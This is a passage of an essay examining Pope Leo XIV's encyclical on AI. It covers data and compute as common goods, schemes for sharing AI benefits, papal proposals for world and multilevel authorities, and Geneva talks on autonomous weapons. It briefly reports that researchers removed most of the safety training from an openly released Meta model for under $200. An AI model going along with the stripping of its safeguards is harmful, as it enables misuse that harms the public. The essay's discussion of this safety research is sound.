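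Leo also ties subsidiarity to solidarity, warning in paragraph 73 that subsidiarity without solidarity "ends up becoming merely the protection of particular interests". An example would be a rich country that invoked its right to decide for itself in order to keep the benefits of AI at home.

### Goods that exist for everyone

The universal destination of goods is a limit on property. Popes long applied it mostly to land, factories and natural resources. In paragraph 67 Leo adds "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data". In paragraph 108 he calls data "the product of many contributors" and asks people to think creatively about managing it as a common or shared good.

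The pope does not reject private ownership of the technology or its data, but he says that data cannot be left "solely" in private hands. Thomas Aquinas made a similar distinction in the thirteenth century. He argued that people may own things privately because they look after their own property better, but that they should be ready to share its use with those in need.

Data and algorithms are easier to share than land in one respect. A farmer who gives up a field can no longer plant it, but a hospital that shares anonymised scans still has them. Computing power is more like land, because two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time.

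Paragraph 108 also fits the way developers make language models. If a model built from the writing of a billion people earned its developer $10 billion, sharing all of it equally would give each writer $10. No single contribution is worth much, but the developer could not have built the model without all of them together. American courts have so far treated the matter as one of private property. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, after the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Authors with registered copyrights could claim the money, but people whose forum posts went into the same models received nothing.

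The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse reached the same conclusion about data as Leo without relying on theology. He argues that American law treats data as a private commodity even though it is produced collectively and its uses have public consequences. International trade law often favors private control too. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government to demand a company's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in that country, though regulators may still require disclosure for a particular investigation.

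Risse mainly criticizes Leo XIV for leaving out institutions. Leo XIII had at least endorsed trade unions as an answer to industrial capital, but Risse finds nothing as definite in *Magnifica Humanitas*, not even an explanation of how to manage data as a common good.

### Schemes for sharing data, compute and revenue

Other people have supplied some of the missing designs. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of recorded speech from about 2,500 volunteers in ten days and used it to build Māori speech recognition. It has refused to sell the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori people. This is probably the nearest thing to paragraph 108 in practice, and it also satisfies subsidiarity, since the people who produced the data control it. It works because the speakers form a community with an institution they trust,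 whereas the billion people who wrote the internet's content have no such community or institution.

The Cali Fund, set up under the UN's biodiversity convention, deals with data whose contributors are more scattered. Drug and cosmetics companies, among others, profit from digital records of genetic sequences that scientists took from plants and animals worldwide. Since February 2025 the fund has invited large companies in these industries to pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, with at least half of the money to support indigenous peoples and local communities. Payment is voluntary, and companies gave almost nothing in the first months. At the revenue rate, an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would be asked for $20 million.

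Most schemes for providing computing power are national or regional. India's government subsidises time on tens of thousands of chips for start-ups and researchers, and the EU gives small companies access to its public supercomputers. These arrangements suit a country or bloc that can afford the machines.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution that encouraged help for developing countries with AI training and infrastructure but provided no money. That September, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to supply computing power, data and models to countries without them, and a framework for sharing data under common rules. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund.

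Split equally, the fund would give each of the 134 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77 about $22 million. That would buy roughly 560 top-end chips at $40,000 apiece, with nothing left for electricity or staff. A country could use the money to train engineers and adapt existing models to its languages, but not to build a frontier model. The fund is useful as a measure of solidarity, but it would hardly change who owns the technology.

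The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to raise larger sums. Developers would promise to give away a share of their profits if those profits became very large relative to the world economy. In one sample schedule, they would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, and 20 per cent on the next band. With world output at $110 trillion, a company that made $500 billion in a year would owe $3.9 billion, a little more than Guterres's whole fund. One that made $2 trillion would owe about $190 billion. A company might make the promise because it costs little today, but somebody would have to enforce it once that company had become the richest in history.

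### Access and misuse

Sharing the technology widely can make it harder to keep from people who would misuse it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from a chat model that Meta had released openly. If paragraph 67 means that algorithms are goods for everyone, including terrorists, it seems to conflict with the limit on pathogen models.

Restricting access to a model's weights conflicts with a right to benefit from the model only if that right includes possessing a copy. Hospitals lock up morphine even though it should be available to every patient in pain. A developer can let people in every country use a model through its own servers while refusing dangerous requests, and a windfall payment can share the income without releasing the weights. Engineers may also be able to make open models safer. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered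 documents about dangerous biology out of the training data of small models, which then resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject. The models could still use such information if it was supplied in the prompt.

However, a clinic in Malawi that uses a foreign model through a company's servers can lose access when the company raises its fees or a government imposes sanctions. The clinic therefore remains under the kind of unilateral power that Leo criticises in paragraph 71. A reasonable compromise would be to share weights freely for models that pass agreed safety tests, and to guarantee supervised access to the few that fail, on terms that the company cannot change alone. That guarantee would need an international agreement. Sharing weights would also mean more developers and more copies to watch, which would make any oversight body's work harder.

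### Incentives to invest

Companies spend heavily on research because they expect to profit from it, and ITIF argues that some market power is justified because firms must recover those costs, especially in chips. If a government made developers hand over their best algorithms on the day of release, they would probably develop fewer of them.

A treaty that goes too far in this direction can keep countries from joining, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did. The 1982 convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and required mining companies to transfer technology on commercial terms. The United States and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 negotiators dropped the compulsory transfer, and many of those countries then joined, but the United States never ratified the convention. A rule on sharing AI would have very little technology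 to share if the country with the leading companies refused to join.

Leo's principle allows milder rules. Patents expire, usually after twenty years, so that inventors can earn a return and everyone else can use the invention afterwards. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates licences that let other manufacturers make cheap versions of patented drugs for poorer countries, while the inventor still charges full price in rich ones. An AI developer could license its models in the same way and lose few sales, since most customers in poorer countries could not have paid full price.

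The objection also has less force against Leo than against most politicians. He has asked for AI to develop more slowly, so a rule that made investors somewhat less willing to finance the next frontier model would not trouble him much. He should be troubled if the rule also delayed new medicines, which is a good argument for exempting medical research from the strictest sharing rules.

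## From a world public authority to cooperation at many levels

Under the principle of subsidiarity, a few decisions about AI should be made above the level of the state, but the principle does not determine what kind of body should make them. Since 1963 popes have called for a world public authority to deal with problems that states cannot solve alone. They first had nuclear war in mind, and later the economy and the climate. Each pope has described the authority differently, so a diplomat who wants to cite the tradition in favour of an AI agency has to choose a version.

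### John XXIII's argument

Six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII (1963), in *Pacem in Terris*, argued that the world needed a public authority of its own. His reasoning runs from paragraph 130 to paragraph 141:

1. Countries now depend on one another so much that there is a universal common good, which includes peace and security, and no state can pursue its own interests properly in isolation.
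2. Rulers used to provide for this good through diplomacy and treaties, but they now largely fail.
3. Public authority exists to promote the common good, so it needs a structure that can do this as conditions change.
4. Worldwide problems therefore require a public authority with "power, organization and means co-extensive with these problems".
5. All nations must consent to this authority. It must protect human rights and leave states the functions that belong to them.

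John XXIII wrote that the rulers' failure was no reflection on their sincerity, because they were all on an equal footing and none had enough authority to settle matters.

Even sincere governments that understand the benefits of cooperating can fail to cooperate. Suppose ten countries can each spend $1 billion on testing AI models, and each billion prevents $3 billion of damage, spread evenly over all ten. A country that pays gets back only $300 million from its own spending, so it loses $700 million whatever the others do. Yet if all ten pay, each is $2 billion better off than if none do.

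The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. The example shows that something has to change the countries' incentives, but it doesn't have to be a public authority. Each country could promise to pay only if the others did, or they could restrict trade with any country that refused. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied farmers and fishers who had shared water or fishing grounds for generations without a central manager. She later recommended a "polycentric" approach to climate change, with many centres of decision instead of one.

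Most of Ostrom's successful cases, however, involved small communities whose members could see what their neighbours were taking. Governments cannot watch each other's AI companies in this way. John's case for a common authority is therefore stronger for checking what happens inside a data centre than for, say, labelling AI-generated pictures, which anyone can look at.

The fifth step creates its own difficulty, because if every nation must consent, any nation can refuse. John reasoned that if the powerful nations imposed an authority by force, others would fear that it served the interests of a few, and he thought they were right to resist. He also wrote that it was not the authority's role to limit the sphere of action of individual states, which an AI body would do if it stopped a government from approving a dangerous model.

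Part of this conflict is only apparent, because no state can protect its people from every model released abroad. A world body that took on this job would not be taking it from the states. Each state would still lose the freedom to approve whatever it liked, and John's text contains no rule for deciding when the added protection justifies that loss.

John hoped that the United Nations would progressively adapt its structure to its tasks, and he reminded impatient reformers that all things must be "of gradual growth". Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, recalls in The Tablet (2026), a British Catholic weekly, that the *New York Times* ran the headline "Pope John Urges a World Nation to Guard Peace", and observes that it exaggerated the message. John wanted the nations to continue to exist, with an authority above them that made their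 own work easier.

### Economic versions, from 1991 to 2011

John Paul II applied the idea to the economy in *Centesimus Annus* (1991), asking for "effective international agencies" that would "oversee and direct the economy to the common good", a task he thought beyond even the most powerful state. Asking for "agencies" in the plural is more modest than asking for a general authority, and would fit a world with separate bodies for trade, finance and perhaps AI.

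The most demanding papal call for a world authority came during the financial crisis. In paragraph 67 of his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI (2009) wrote of an "urgent need of a true world political authority" to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament and food security, protect the environment and regulate migration, among other things. He also wanted the UN reformed so that the idea of a family of nations could "acquire real teeth".

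John had written mostly about the authority's purpose. Benedict XVI added that it must be able to make all parties comply with its decisions and with measures that states had agreed in other international forums. Otherwise, he warned, the balance of power among the strongest nations would shape international law.

Benedict also set limits on the authority, which would have to be regulated by law and respect subsidiarity and solidarity. In paragraph 57 he warned against a universal power "of a tyrannical nature" and wanted globalisation to be governed at several levels that work together. In paragraph 72 he denied that peace was a technical product that governments could create through agreements alone. He thought such efforts would last only if they rested on sound values and took account of the people affected.

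Two years later the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then the Vatican's department for social questions, tried to turn paragraph 67 into policy. Its October 2011 note on reforming the international financial system proposed a global public authority with the UN as its starting point. It also suggested a tax on financial transactions and a kind of "central world bank". States would gradually transfer some of their powers to regional bodies as well as to a world authority.

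The American Catholic writer George Weigel objected that the note came from the lower ranks of the Curia and did not speak for the pope. He was right about its rank, but the note is still useful to anyone designing an AI agency because it shows what happens when Vatican officials go from stating principles to proposing institutions. A reader who accepts Benedict's argument may reasonably reject a world central bank, and could just as reasonably reject a Vatican blueprint for an AI inspectorate.

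### Francis and multilateralism from below

In paragraph 175 of *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Francis asked for "stronger and more efficiently organized international institutions", with officials appointed fairly by agreement among governments and the power to impose sanctions. He then quoted Benedict's paragraph 67, so he had not yet moved away from the idea of a world authority.

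Francis began to qualify the idea of a world public authority in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), an encyclical on human fraternity. He wrote that a world authority regulated by law need not be "a personal authority", but should at least promote more effective world organisations. He still wanted international institutions to have the power to impose sanctions. He also called for UN reform, with clear legal limits to prevent a few countries from taking it over, and preferred multilateral agreements to bilateral ones because they better protect weaker countries.

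*Laudate Deum*, Francis's October 2023 letter on the climate crisis, goes further. Francis warned against confusing multilateralism, in which many states act together under common rules, with a world authority concentrated in one person or "an elite with excessive power". He wanted a "multilateralism 'from below'", in which citizens' groups put pressure on governments. His example was the 1997 treaty against landmines, which campaigners and medium-sized countries such as Canada pushed through after talks in the usual UN forum stalled.

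More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 five countries on or near Russia's border, including Poland and Finland, gave notice that they were leaving. The treaty supports Francis's claim that outsiders can start an agreement, but it also shows that the most powerful states may stay out and that others may leave when they feel threatened.

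Francis wanted binding rules as well as pressure from below. He called for a binding treaty on AI about two months after *Laudate Deum*.

### Leo's diagnosis

In paragraph 64 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV invites everyone to think of "more effective international institutions" that can protect the global common good "without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations". He also wants people to cooperate in ways that "respect the various levels of the global community", with every level sharing responsibility for that good.

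In paragraphs 201 to 203 of the fifth chapter, on the crisis of multilateralism, Leo praises what the UN has done for peace and development but finds it weak and in need of "profound reforms". The phrase is broad and could include changes to the Security Council veto or to how the UN pays its staff. He adds that this is "not simply a question of technical adjustments", because nations are also in a crisis of convictions and values.

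In 1963 John XXIII thought rulers meant well but lacked the right structure. But Leo thinks their convictions have weakened too, and that a "culture of power" feeds on the crisis by making war seem normal. In *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, notes Leo's concern that "might makes right" is replacing the force of international law.

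Better institutions might be enough if John was right, but if Leo is right, governments could reform the UN and then ignore it. Leo's diagnosis fits the present better, since states have ignored many rules that they understood and had accepted. But it also makes the remedy slower, because nobody can negotiate a change of values, while AI companies release new models every few months.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that even a nation of devils could set up a good state if they were intelligent, because well-designed laws would turn their selfish aims against one another. A treaty on AI could likewise work without waiting for states to become more moral, if they lost more by cheating than they gained. Somebody would still have to propose the treaty and others accept it, and Leo's moral appeal is probably more useful at that stage than in daily enforcement.

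### Testing Banchoff's reading

Banchoff argues that Leo has changed the tradition's emphasis. Earlier popes wanted stronger international institutions to deal with global problems, while Leo, on this reading, wants international, national and local institutions to govern AI together. Banchoff thinks a major reason is the power of transnational companies. He does not claim that Leo rejects strong international bodies, but says they must work alongside effective national and local ones.

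Leo's wording supports this in several places. He writes of institutions, levels and forms of cooperation in the plural, and says the levels share responsibility. The point about companies is also sound. The authority John proposed was meant to stand above governments and solve problems they could not. When private companies hold the power, such an authority can reach them only through the states where they operate, so national regulators have to be part of the plan.

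Banchoff quotes Leo's call for "new collaborative efforts" among political leaders, labour organisations, business and scientists as a general statement about governing AI, but it comes from paragraph 155, which is about work. Labour organisations are obvious partners in jobs policy, but the sentence does not show that Leo wants unions to help decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The contrast with earlier popes is also less sharp than a few quotations suggest. John XXIII applied subsidiarity to his world authority, and Benedict wanted several layers of authority. Banchoff acknowledges that these popes all opposed centralised institutions that would take over the legitimate power of states. The larger change came in 2023, when Francis separated multilateralism from the idea of a single authority and looked to groups outside government.

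Banchoff therefore describes Leo's position correctly but gives him too much credit for reaching it. Leo differs from Benedict mainly on who makes the final decision. Benedict wanted an authority that could make everyone comply with its decisions. Leo's call for shared responsibility leaves open who decides when a national regulator approves a model and an international panel objects.

Scheffer finds even less institutional novelty. He reads the encyclical as closely echoing established international law, and suggests it could be viewed as an updated statement of corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies should go beyond their legal duties to society. He mentions the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, which create no new legal obligations. This reading of the encyclical fairly describes what Leo asks of companies, but it leaves out too much. Scheffer himself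 quotes Leo's demand to subject data and technology to "public oversight", which a company cannot provide for itself.

### The fear of a world government

Some critics think a world authority would be dangerous even if it worked. The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony argued in *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018) that the Hebrew Bible prefers a world of independent nations to a universal empire. A reader who agrees with him could use Leo's image of Babel to argue against a global AI regulator, since a single set of rules for all AI might become another "single direction". The investor Peter Thiel has suggested in recent lectures and interviews that the Antichrist could come to power by promising to protect people from AI and other catastrophes, and would then rule a world state.

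In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan expressed a similar fear on secular grounds. He observed that totalitarian governments have had to compete with freer countries, which their subjects could compare with their own and sometimes flee to. A totalitarian world government would have no such rivals, so it could last much longer. AI increases this danger because software can read everyone's messages far more cheaply than any secret police could.

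The popes share some of the worry, since Benedict warned about tyranny and Francis about an elite. A body with authority over a few AI models would also fall far short of a world government. It would have no army, collect no taxes from citizens and leave schools, courts and most of the economy alone. The critics can reply that limited bodies grow, and that whoever controls the world's supply of advanced chips controls more of the economy every year. That is a good reason to define the body's powers narrowly in its founding treaty and require periodic renewal by governments.

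Even without a regulator, one company or government with a decisive lead in AI could impose its choices on everyone else, with no treaty to limit it. A critic who fears concentrated power therefore has to weigh that risk against the risk of a powerful regulator. Several inspectorates that check one another, along the lines of Leo's cooperation at many levels, would reduce the danger from the regulator more than Benedict's world public authority would.

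### Whether anyone has consented

Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, argued in 1999 that international organisations are not democratic and probably cannot become so. Citizens already struggle to control their own country's foreign policy, and they would have even less influence over officials in Geneva who answer to nearly two hundred governments. Dahl concluded that people should count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage of these organisations, but not that countries should leave them.

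John XXIII required the consent of nations, but that does not answer this, because a dictator can ratify a treaty without asking anyone. Voting by country also treats individuals very unequally. If each state had one vote in an AI body, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Voting by population would give India and China over a third of the votes between them, which many small countries would reject.

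Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied to this kind of criticism in 2009, arguing that international bodies can improve democracy at home by limiting the influence of special interests, protecting minorities and giving the public better information. An AI body that published its test results would keep voters better informed, since they currently learn about a model's dangers largely from the company that sells it.

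Countries such as Kenya have no say in how American companies train their models, so even one seat on an international committee would be a gain for them. The objection has more force for Americans, who would give up some control over companies that Congress can regulate. They might accept the loss if China accepted the same limits, but an American president would have to persuade the Senate that China had done so.

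### Whether states would obey

A third group of critics doubts that a world authority would work. The Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that governments cannot create a community by decree. People obey a national government partly because they already feel they belong together, and he thought the world had too little of that feeling to support a common government. The realist political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do.

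Some of what John XXIII wrote invites this criticism. He held that lasting peace cannot consist in an equal supply of weapons "but only in mutual trust". States most need an authority when they do not trust each other. In the preceding paragraph, though, he asked for disarmament with "an effective system of mutual control", a safeguard that cautious military planners would also want.

The World Trade Organization is evidence for the realists. Its Appellate Body could issue binding rulings in trade disputes, and a government that won could retaliate with tariffs, so it came close to having the power to ensure compliance that Benedict wanted. The United States disliked some of the rulings and, while remaining a member of the organisation, blocked the appointment of new judges. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals.

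The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of governments acting together on a global problem without a world authority. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They made staying out of the treaty more expensive than complying by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined and later setting up a fund to help poorer members switch. Every UN member has joined, and countries have eliminated nearly all production of the listed substances.

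AI is a harder case because governments expect military and economic advantages from leading in it. Manufacturers could replace most of the ozone-destroying chemicals at a moderate cost, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them. The ozone treaty shows that states can keep an ambitious agreement, but the United States and China might still not keep one that limited their best models.

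In paragraph 218 Leo recommends a "healthy realism", which he contrasts elsewhere with a "false realism that insists that there is no alternative" to the pursuit of military power. The distinction is only a partial answer to Mearsheimer. Someone can accept that states follow their interests and still try to change what is in their interest, as the ozone negotiators did. But that is a reason to write treaties with inspections and penalties, and Leo says much less about those than about changing the culture.

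### Four versions of an AI body

The table sets out what an AI body might look like if its designers followed each version of the idea.

| Version | Legal basis | Members | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John XXIII, 1963 | A treaty, or a UN that adapts gradually | All nations, by consent | Finding solutions to problems too hard for single states | Human rights, and the functions of states |
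| Benedict XVI, 2009 | A charter that makes decisions binding | All nations | Making every party comply | Law, subsidiarity and solidarity |
| Francis, 2015 to 2023 | Treaties among many states | Governments, under pressure from citizens' groups | Sanctions | No concentration of power in one person or elite |
| Leo XIV, 2026 | National laws, shared international rules and a reformed UN | States, working with companies, unions and scientists | Divided between levels | The diversity of peoples and nations |

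The differences matter most when a government disagrees with the rest of the world. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained, which gives useful help in making a pathogen. Its government approves because it hopes the model will become the world standard.

The body John proposed could take up the case because other countries cannot protect themselves alone, but only if the company's government had agreed to join. The body Benedict proposed could order that government to stop the release. States would probably have to amend the UN Charter to give the UN such a power. An amendment requires ratification by two thirds of the members, or 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could therefore each block it.

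A group of willing states could follow Francis's approach without waiting for those five by agreeing to shut the company out of their markets if it published the weights. A developer with large sales in Europe, India and Brazil might well give in. The threat would be much weaker against a company that earned its money at home. Once the weights were online, sanctions could punish the company but could not recall the copies.

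Under Leo's many levels of cooperation, the company's own staff, the national regulator and foreign governments would each have a chance to stop the release, but each might assume that another had checked the model. States could reduce that risk by agreeing that no developer may publish the weights of a very capable model until two public testing institutes, one of them abroad, have approved it. The foreign institute could then block a release that the home government wanted, without any world body giving orders to either country. But it would need access to the model before publication, which the home government would have to allow.

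## Disarming AI: weapons and the arms race

At the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV said he had deliberately chosen a strong word when he asked people to "disarm" AI. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and wanted AI freed "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He meant weapons, but also algorithms that keep people from healthcare or a job. He added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, so disarming it does not mean giving it up.

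The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited. A government can dismantle its warheads and keep its power stations, but an army can use the same AI model to plan both air strikes and medicine deliveries, so there is no separate military model to dismantle.

### What there is to disarm

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo applies the idea of disarming AI to three problems that need different policies: the military use of AI, the commercial and geopolitical race to build it, and monopoly control over it.

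For military use, "disarm" is nearly literal. Governments would ban some weapons, restrict others and keep people in charge of decisions to kill. They have banned a weapon before it came into general use in the past, when they agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently.

The race is harder to stop because every serious competitor has to accept limits at about the same time. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. Limits on AI training would be harder to check, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the chips inside are doing.

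Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. However, competition authorities tend to treat a pact between rivals to delay products as a cartel, so governments might have to authorise the pact.

When applied to monopoly control, "disarming" is figurative, and the remedies are competition law, public computing and shared data. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Maryann Cusimano Love stresses this side of the appeal, in which citizens, AI builders and governments all take part so that a technological elite does not make the pivotal decisions alone.

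These aims can conflict. Splitting a dominant developer into three puts three companies in the race instead of one. A treaty that licenses only a few careful developers may slow the race, but it makes those developers harder to challenge. A government that wants to disarm AI in every sense would have to decide in each case which danger is worse.

### Machines and the decision to kill

In paragraph 198 of his encyclical, Leo rules out entrusting lethal decisions to machines. Vatican diplomats had raised the subject in Geneva by November 2013, when Tomasi (2013) addressed the states that had signed a convention on conventional weapons (*Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*). In August 2024 Archbishop Balestrero said in Geneva that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a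 Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

The Holy See gives two main reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. The first is that they "can never be morally responsible subjects" capable of complying with the laws of war, as the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* argues. The second is that those laws require human judgment. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), a Holy See working paper of November 2026 holds that applying these rules takes human virtues that no machine can exercise.

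The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued the opposite since the 2000s. In his view, soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and a robot has none of these. It can also hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it does not need to protect itself. If robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Arkin's argument is fairly strong on telling people and objects apart, since a camera with good software may well recognise an ambulance faster than a tired gunner would. It is weaker on weighing harm against military advantage. Someone has to decide whether destroying a radio mast is worth the likely deaths of two people living next to it, and there is no correct answer on which to train a machine. Even if a weapon were very accurate, it would still be unclear who answers for its mistakes. A state could make the commander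 legally responsible, but a commander who could not have predicted what the weapon would do might reasonably object.

The Holy See also objects to lethal autonomous weapons for a reason that applies however well any single weapon works. In the working paper, it warned that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid escalation, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Something similar happened on the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. Escalation between armies would be harder to stop because they have no common authority that can suspend a battle as an exchange can suspend trading.

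### Whether just war theory is outdated

In paragraph 192, Leo also says that just war theory is outdated. Christian thinkers since Augustine have used the theory to judge when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. The current version, in the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, allows armed defence only if the damage from the aggressor is lasting, grave and certain, other means have failed, there is a serious prospect of success, and the defence would not cause worse evils than it prevents.

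Cardinal Michael Czerny repeated the claim when he presented the encyclical in Sofia in November 2026. According to InfoVaticana, he said the pope considers the theory superseded. Francis had come close to this position in *Fratelli Tutti*, where he wrote that it is now very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war. Repetition is a factor in the Second Vatican Council's test of papal authority, so Catholics cannot easily dismiss Leo's statement as a slip.

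But the same council's bishops wrote in 1965 that governments have a right to lawful defence once every effort at peace has failed. If the old principles are obsolete, a Catholic in Kyiv might ask which ones should guide her government. Treating the whole just war tradition as outdated would also undermine part of the Holy See's argument against autonomous weapons, because the rules about civilians and excessive harm that it relies on in Geneva grew largely out of that tradition.

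A defender of Leo can reply by distinguishing the reasons for starting a war from the conduct of soldiers within it. States have written the rules of conduct into treaties, which bind armies whatever theologians think of just war theory. Governments have often abused the criteria for starting a war, since nearly every ruler who starts one calls it just. The working paper fits this narrower reading, because it keeps to the laws of war and does not question armed defence. That reading is also easier to reconcile with the Council. Both pacifists and defenders of just war theory can support a ban on lethal weapons that select their own targets.

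### A targeting system that outpaces its officer

The prohibition in paragraph 198 is easy to apply to a drone that hunts people by itself, but many armies are more interested in software that recommends targets and leaves the final decision to an officer.

Suppose such a system combines drone video, phone records and radar, and recommends 240 strikes in a 12-hour shift. An officer needs 20 minutes to review each one properly, because she has to check who is in the building and whether a smaller weapon would do. At that rate she can review 36 in her shift. Reviewing all 240 would leave her three minutes for each.

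Suppose also that one recommendation in ten is wrong, and that a proper review catches eight errors out of ten while a three-minute look catches two. She would approve about 19 strikes on the wrong people if she looked briefly at every recommendation, but fewer than one if she reviewed 36 properly and let the rest lapse.

She presses the button either way, so the army can say that a human made every decision. Leo asks for more than that. On 30 October he said that decisions on the use of force need "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

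A reviewer's oversight of the strikes a machine recommends is effective only if she can refuse one without getting in trouble with a commander who expects 240 approvals. She is hardly informed after three minutes with a summary and a score. As for responsibility, a court could convict her of approving a strike on a family, but the commander who set the pace would deserve more of the blame. At three minutes a strike, the machine in practice makes most of the decisions that Pope Leo reserves for people.

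The army could fix this by capping the system at 36 recommendations per officer or by putting seven officers on the shift. Its generals may object that an enemy who doesn't wait for reviews will strike first, and that each lapsed recommendation might have been for a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire. This objection is serious in a war for survival, but it is a weak reason to rush a strike on someone at home in bed. It applies mainly to urgent targets, which the army could review first.

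In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person that an AI system called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts must check each target independently.

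A treaty might not cover the officer's system, because the officer intervenes, if only for three minutes. The negotiators' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The delegates have debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). If they define it to include enough time and information, the treaty could cover such systems. Otherwise, an army could avoid the ban by adding a button for human approval.

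### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that they extend by adding protocols on particular kinds of weapons, such as the one banning blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The Holy See is a party and has the same rights in these talks as the United States or Russia, although it cannot vote in the UN General Assembly.

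The Holy See has asked for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, with little success. In December 2021 it expressed disappointment at the minimal progress toward negotiations (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*). That year its diplomats also proposed an international organisation for AI, an idea Archbishop Gallagher took to the General Assembly two years later. They repeated the proposal in a 2026 working paper. According to InfoVaticana, the paper would have the organisation supervise the development of these weapons.

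Under the working paper's proposal, states would stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while they negotiate a binding agreement. The agreement would ban weapons that target human beings or are likely to cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. States could probably keep a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, as long as it did not endanger people nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC, 2026) includes unpredictable weapons among those to ban, and connects the ICRC's position with the encyclical.

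In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In August 2026, he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people. They saw the convention's Review Conference in November as the clearest opportunity to start negotiating. Silverman reports that Leo backed them on 30 October by appealing directly to the states due to meet in Geneva.

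The preparations had gone fairly well. Since 2023, a group of government experts had been working under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

Support was also growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 there were more than 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban. In November the campaign counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure also includes states that were merely open to negotiating, so part of the increase may come from a looser definition.

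### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block the mandate, even though the conference had 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the states that wanted a binding protocol.

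The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its Defense Department already had a policy, updated in 2023, requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A government can interpret that phrase for itself and change the policy without outside approval.

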